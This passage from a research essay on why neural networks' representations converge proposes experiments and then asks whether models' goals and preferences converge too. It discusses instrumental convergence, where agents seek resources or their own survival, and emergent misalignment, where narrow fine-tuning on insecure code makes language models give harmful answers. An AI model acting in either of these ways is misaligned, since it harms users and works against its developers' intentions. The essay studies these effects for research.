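The coefficient for training images is particularly hard to interpret. The feature is the smaller of the two models' image counts, and eleven of the representations come from models listed as having seen no images, so it is zero in 264 of the 435 pairs. It therefore mostly indicates whether both models have seen any images. The pairs are also not independent, since each representation appears in 29 of them. The regression has no feature for the number of tasks, the loss or the strength of a simplicity bias, so it can't be used to compare the three hypotheses.

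Such a study can show which properties predict alignment and whether the answer depends on the similarity measure. It can also suggest causes to test. Observational evidence is stronger when the models stay the same and only the inputs change, because size and architecture then can't explain the difference. In another experiment, Bangachev and colleagues compared the same pairs of text models on common and rare English words. Nearest-neighbour agreement was higher for common words, and the drop for rarer words roughly tracked 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The error in an average shrinks at the same rate as the number of examples grows. Rare words differ from common ones in other ways, but the trend remained when the researchers used only nouns or only words that form a single token.

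### A proposed factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors, so it can show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. Nobody appears to have run one that covers all three hypotheses, so the design and predictions below are a proposal.

The main experiment would have three factors, each with three levels:

- **Number of tasks.** Each network learns one, two or four tasks from a pool of eight that all depend on the same hidden variables, as in Park's city-map experiment.
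- **Size.** Networks have one of three widths, with feature learning held constant. Researchers compare them when they first reach a common loss on each task, and again at the end of training.
- **Strength of the bias.** The starting weights are small, medium or large, and there is no weight decay.

With two architectures, this makes 54 combinations. For each one, researchers would draw two task sets with no task in common and train two networks with different seeds on each set. They would do this five times, giving 20 networks per combination and 1,080 in all, about a third as many as Huang and colleagues trained. Comparing networks trained on different task sets would test the effect of breadth, while comparing those trained on the same tasks with different seeds would test the other factors.

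Every network would train on the same inputs, labeled with the answers to one, two or four tasks depending on the network, so the number of inputs and the number of examples per task would stay constant. Networks with more tasks would still receive more labels. To control for this, some single-task networks should receive four copies of the same answer, each with independent noise.

A second, smaller experiment would test the training-noise account. All networks would learn the same tasks from noisy labels by plain stochastic gradient descent. Researchers would turn weight decay on or off, use small batches or the whole dataset at each step, and give the two networks in a pair either the same inputs or differently scaled ones. Training 20 networks for each of the eight combinations would add 160 networks to the total.

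The table shows what should happen to alignment if each cause acted alone.

| Change | Task breadth | Capacity | Simplicity bias | Training noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks, with separate task sets | rises | no change | no change | no prediction, because the labels differ |
| Larger networks, at the end of training | no change | rises | rises | no change above a minimum width |
| Larger networks, at the same loss | no change | no change | rises | no change above a minimum width, if training is long enough |
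| Smaller starting weights | no change | no change | rises | no change after long training |
| Small batches instead of the whole dataset, without weight decay | no change | no change | no clear prediction | rises |
| Weight decay added, same inputs, small batches | no change | no change | rises | little change |
| Weight decay added, differently scaled inputs, small batches | no change | no change | rises | falls |

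The last row contains the opposite predictions about weight decay. The prediction in the simplicity column depends on the assumption that any stronger preference for simple solutions makes networks more alike. But in the earlier example with two modes, weight decay makes networks more alike if they have the same inputs, and less alike if their inputs are scaled differently and noise has already aligned them.

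The effect of a simplicity bias may also depend on the number of tasks. In the plane example, suppose one network learns x₁ and another learns x₂. Each also keeps a spare feature of equal size, in a random direction at right angles to the one it learned. Their CKA averages 5/8. A bias strong enough to remove the spare features lowers it to 0. Now suppose both networks need x₁ and x₂, but one also keeps 3x₃. Removing that feature raises CKA from 0.16 to 1. The same bias therefore makes the narrow networks less similar and the broad ones more similar. So *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* could be right in suggesting that limits on energy or computation could make specialized systems diverge, and Vafidis and colleagues could also be right in arguing that such limits could help networks with diverse tasks converge.

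### Choosing the measurements

Researchers should report both CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score, calibrated against shuffled pairings, because the causes may affect them differently. In one experiment with 250,000 training images, Shi and colleagues unexpectedly found that networks trained without weight decay agreed on nearest neighbours in all 96 pairs. Weight decay still made the relative distances between images more alike across networks, an effect that a study using only nearest neighbours could have missed.

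Researchers should also choose the layers in advance. Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers can reverse a trend with model size. For the first LLaMA models, calibration changed the rank correlation between size and CKA with vision models from 0.68 to −0.85. The threshold for chance agreement depends mainly on the layers with the most effective dimensions, and it rose faster with size than the score did. At the middle and last layers, the trend in CKA with size kept its direction after calibration in all four model families tested. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over layers, which may partly explain why the trend in CKA disappeared from their results. However, the LLaMA comparison had only three sizes, and depth and width increased together.

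Shuffling shows how much agreement to expect by chance, but it does not account for similarity that comes from a shared design. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained language models scored higher than trained ones on shared nearest neighbours (0.592 compared with 0.435) and on CKA. The trained networks in each combination therefore need to be compared with untrained ones.

Matching networks on loss may not remove the effects of training history. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) studied small image networks that had reached the same accuracy through different training histories. Differences in CKA persisted through 50,000 updates. Large networks often reach a given loss sooner than small ones, so networks matched on loss may differ in how long they were trained. Researchers could also match the number of updates if they recorded alignment throughout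 training.

### What would refute each account

The multitask scaling hypothesis would be wrong for these networks if similarity between networks with separate task sets did not rise with the number of tasks. If similarity did rise, but the single-task networks with four noisy labels became just as similar, the amount of information in the labels would be a better explanation than the number of tasks.

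The capacity hypothesis would fail if larger networks came closer to the lowest possible loss without their hidden layers becoming more alike. If size raised similarity just as much at a fixed loss as at the end of training, the hypothesis could still be right that large networks converge, but it would be wrong that they converge because they get closer to the lowest loss. The dynamics of Huang and colleagues' networks already give some reason to doubt that explanation.

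To test simplicity bias, researchers would first have to check, using a measure of simplicity chosen in advance, that smaller starting weights produced simpler solutions. If they did, but the representations of networks trained on the same tasks became no more alike, that form of the hypothesis would be wrong. The claim that the bias strengthens with size needs a separate test, and would be wrong if larger networks found no simpler solutions than smaller ones at the same loss.

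Two results would count against the training-noise account. The first is that networks with different starting weights become as similar when trained on the whole dataset at each step as when trained on small batches. The second is that weight decay makes networks with differently scaled inputs more alike after noise has had time to align them. Changing the labels would be another test. In the two-mode example, doubling one label should give that mode four times the hidden variance of the other under training noise, but only twice as much under weight decay. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* describes the effect of changing labels as a prediction that experiments have not yet confirmed. These tests are strict only for linear networks, because the theorem does not cover nonlinear ones.

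Some versions of these claims are too vague to refute. If "more tasks" can mean more labels, more text or a broader objective, almost any rise in similarity counts as support. The capacity hypothesis assumes enough data, good optimization and a shared optimum, so a defender can blame any failure on one of these conditions unless researchers define and check them beforehand. The claim that networks prefer simple solutions predicts little without a measure of simplicity, because two possible measures, small weights and low activity, can favour opposite solutions. The training-noise account is similarly hard to refute if its supporters attribute every imperfect match to one of the six known exceptions without showing that the exception applies.

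## Whether the same pressures would make goals and policies converge

Two systems could represent the world in the same way and still pursue different goals. This section therefore distinguishes between a system's knowledge of the world, the goals it can represent, the goal it acts on, and its policy, which is the rule that maps its observations to actions. The three hypotheses are mainly about knowledge of the world, and they extend fairly naturally to the goals a system can represent.

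### Two agents with one map

Suppose two agents each move on a three-by-three grid, with columns (x) and rows (y) numbered −1, 0 and 1 and (1, 1) at the top right. At each step an agent moves left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Agent A then receives a reward of x + y for the square it ends on, and agent B receives −(x + y). Both agents have learned where each move leads from each square, and both know the two reward rules.

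| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | all 36 moves | all 36 moves |
| Goals it can represent | x + y and −(x + y) | x + y and −(x + y) |
| Goal it acts on | x + y | −(x + y) |
| Policy | right or up | left or down |

The agents never choose the same move in any square, although two agents that moved at random would agree a quarter of the time.

Measures of representational similarity can miss this difference completely. Suppose a hidden layer contains the position and the reward, so it is (x, y, x + y) in A and (x, y, −x − y) in B. The two layers are mirror images, so their kernels are identical, and CKA, the nearest-neighbour score and linear predictivity are all 1. Stitching would also succeed, because the stitching layer could flip the sign of the reward.

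In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. This orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could be true even if training nearly always produced the same few goals.

Bostrom also argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival. The grid can illustrate this if the top right and bottom left corners are locked and a key to both is in the top left corner, which is worth 0 to either agent. Each agent starts in the centre of its own grid and gives each step's reward 90 per cent of the weight of the previous step's. If it fetches the key, it receives 1, 0 and 1 on the way and 2 on every later step, for a weighted total of 16.4. If it ignores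 the key, it can get 1 on every step, for a total of 10. Both agents therefore fetch the key, by different routes, and then head for opposite corners. If they give each step's reward only half the weight of the previous step's, the totals are 1.75 and 2, and neither agent fetches the key. Instrumental convergence can therefore make parts of two policies alike, but it depends on how much weight the agents give to later rewards, and it doesn't make their goals any more alike.

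Even identical policies are weak evidence of identical goals. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. On the original grid, A would behave the same way if only the top right corner had a reward. The difference in goals would appear if someone locked that corner and removed the key. A would wait on a neighbouring square worth 1, while an agent that cared only about the corner would have no reason to prefer any square.

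Changing an agent's environment can therefore reveal more about its goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that choose better actions with higher probability, according to a known rule. They prove that such an agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant. Similarly, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) combines fifteen kinds of choice test because no single one determines all the parameters of a language model's preferences.

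### What each pressure would do to goals

An agent trained to reach whichever square it is told to must take the destination as an input. Training it on more destinations should improve its map and make its way of representing destinations more standard, but doesn't determine where it goes without an instruction. The theorems that capable agents contain world models are partly about agents like this, which are given their goals from outside. Language models also learn from text by people who want incompatible things, so they must represent many goals to predict it. Training on many tasks is most likely to make models share the disposition that all the tasks reward, which for an assistant is roughly to do what the user asks.

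Greater capacity leads models to a common policy only if their training objectives share an optimum. Huh and colleagues state the same condition for representations. The rewards of agents A and B have different optima, so better training makes their policies less alike. Language models come closest to a shared optimum in pretraining, when they learn to predict similar collections of text. In post-training, developers turn them into assistants by rewarding some answers over others. A larger model may fit its developer's preferences more exactly, but this makes models more alike only to the extent that developers want the same thing.

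Simplicity bias cannot favour A's goal over B's. The two rewards differ only in sign, so they have the same weight norm, rank and frequency, and almost the same description length. It could favour one of two less symmetrical goals, but which one depends on how the agent encodes them. Suppose a flag always stands in the top right corner during training, so that "go to the corner" and "go to the flag" produce the same behaviour. For an agent that receives its position relative to the walls, the corner is the simpler goal, because the flag requires a second position and a subtraction. For an agent that receives its position relative to the flag, the flag is simpler, so the two agents will go to different places if the flag is moved.

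A more hopeful argument is based on John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of learner would arrive at the same high-level concepts. Human values may be among those concepts, since a model can hardly predict what people write without representing what they care about. If a model already represents human values before post-training, connecting its behaviour to that representation may be easier than building an arbitrary goal from scratch.

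The argument gives reason to expect good goals more often than if goals were drawn at random from all possible goals, but it has two gaps. An agent would need the same representation of human values to oppose them as to pursue them. A model could also learn a similar concept just as naturally as "what people value", such as "what people approve of when they rate an answer". Evidence on whether models share human representations is mixed. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models came closer to human ratings of meaning on most dimensions, but not on emotion, which seems relevant to values.

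### Do language models' preferences converge?

The main evidence that they do comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the probability of choosing x over y is

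P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the model chooses x 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, measured by cosine similarity, and suggest overlapping pretraining data as the likely cause. If they are right, models trained on different text might not converge.

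Measurement noise could also account for some of the rise. The same study found that weaker models chose less consistently, while for the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Suppose that any two models' underlying preferences correlate at 0.8, whatever their size. If noise makes up half the variance in small models' measured utilities and a tenth in large models', the measured correlations are 0.40 and 0.72. Preferences would then seem to converge although only their consistency had changed. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models' moral judgments vary less, and leaves open the same two explanations.

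Other researchers doubt that the preferences are coherent. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Without reasoning first, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models met this standard in 25 per cent of cases, the middle one in 54 per cent and the largest in 41 per cent. Reasoning raised the figures to 58, 74 and 59 per cent. The test is strict, because one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure, but that doesn't explain why the largest model did worse than the middle one.

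Context also affects the choices models make. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the choices to five models inside ordinary tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. This is what one would expect if models treat goals partly as inputs. The effect of context was partly shared across models. When asked about subjective qualities of countries, all five moved towards the Global South in video scripts and towards the Global North when they had no task.

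A model may also rank outcomes consistently without working towards the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models, where fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done under an explicit instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it. In *Utility Engineering*, however, the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60 per cent of open-ended questions. Elicited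 preferences seem to predict models' stated choices better than their effort.

Narrower studies have found similar preferences. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google all favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection when giving everyday advice. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that models cluster around a profile that fits only 10.5 per cent of World Values Survey respondents and lies at the most socially approved end of the human range. Pretraining text alone would presumably put models nearer the middle, so this result points to post-training as the cause, although people who write online are not a representative sample. Scale does not always matter, since *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relation between size and answers in three model families.

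Changing a preference gives the most direct evidence of what sets it. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A developer can therefore set at least this preference without building a different model of the world.

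### A shared direction for misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for the internal basis of this effect by subtracting a model's average activity in aligned responses from its average activity in misaligned ones. The resulting directions were very similar in models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Removing the direction found in one model from another model's activity also reduced the second model's misalignment.

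These were fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models, and versions of one model start from the same weights. Shared pretraining and post-training can explain much of the agreement, so the finding is not evidence that separately trained models converge. The same applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), in which three of the five attention heads most associated with misalignment were the same in three versions of one Qwen model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports the explanation from shared training, because a model's activity before the harmful fine-tuning helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

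A common starting point is not always enough. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions across a wider range of fine-tuning data:

| Starting model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
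| Qwen | bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when the datasets had a similar conversational format, but much less so when one dataset was code. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice, 4.5 per cent of answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code version raised it to 15.3 per cent.

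Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested small models from four families, all fine-tuned on the same insecure code. Syed counted how many of 115 answers to non-programming questions contained code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction removed between 21 and 51 such answers, and in three of the families random directions of the same size did almost nothing. Syed then used linear maps to transfer directions between families. Six of the twelve transfers removed between 13 and 46 such answers, but random or orthogonal directions worked about as well. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the families share a specific misalignment direction, although its measure is crude, since unwanted code is not the same as a harmful goal.

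*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that good behaviour in many domains depends on shared internal directions, which narrow fine-tuning can suppress or reverse. Reversing them would resemble changing the sign of a goal while leaving knowledge of the world intact. Li and colleagues' results suggest a less complete change. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, answers became less harmful the further a question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. A single reversed goal would probably affect distant questions as well.

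### Common errors and common answers

Models might also converge on policies by giving the same answers, including wrong ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13 and 33 per cent of the time. On the first leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

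In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Like Gröger and colleagues' calibration, their score corrects for chance, but its chance level depends on the two models' accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes to it.

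Both studies assume that chance would spread errors evenly over the wrong answers, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If models that err choose among three wrong answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two independent models will agree on 54 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, not 33. Weak models that guess at random wouldn't show this effect, but stronger models that respond to what makes an answer tempting would. Errors could become more alike with capability because of how people write test questions, even without common training data. A single model can also distort the results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest common pattern in 24 models' errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small Llama model.

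Baselines matter even more for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events, and lists shared data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the events happened, and two forecasters who knew nothing about them chose probabilities independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at 0.86. The reported correlations therefore can't establish that the models share a bias.

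*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly uniform answers to creative prompts. The original comparison used answers to unrelated prompts, and much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained under a fairer comparison, and asking for variety reliably made the answers more varied.

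*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) has a better baseline, because it compares the sentences that models and human readers picked out. Two models from 2024 agreed 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Agreement between models and readers also rose, but it stopped at the level of agreement between two readers. The models therefore seem to be converging on a standard that people don't share, which counts somewhat against the idea that better models simply absorb human judgment. The result also fits the warning in *Convergence Without Understanding* that models can converge on common failures as well as on the truth.

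None of these comparisons separates the effect of shared text from that of similar post-training. An experiment could separate them by pretraining models on two collections of text with no overlap, then post-training copies of each towards two different sets of preferences. If the models' choices in new situations depended mostly on the text, pretraining would be the main cause. If they depended mostly on the post-training, developers' similar aims would explain more of the resemblance between today's assistants. A preference that appeared in all four groups, although neither post-training target favoured it, would be much better evidence that goals converge by themselves.
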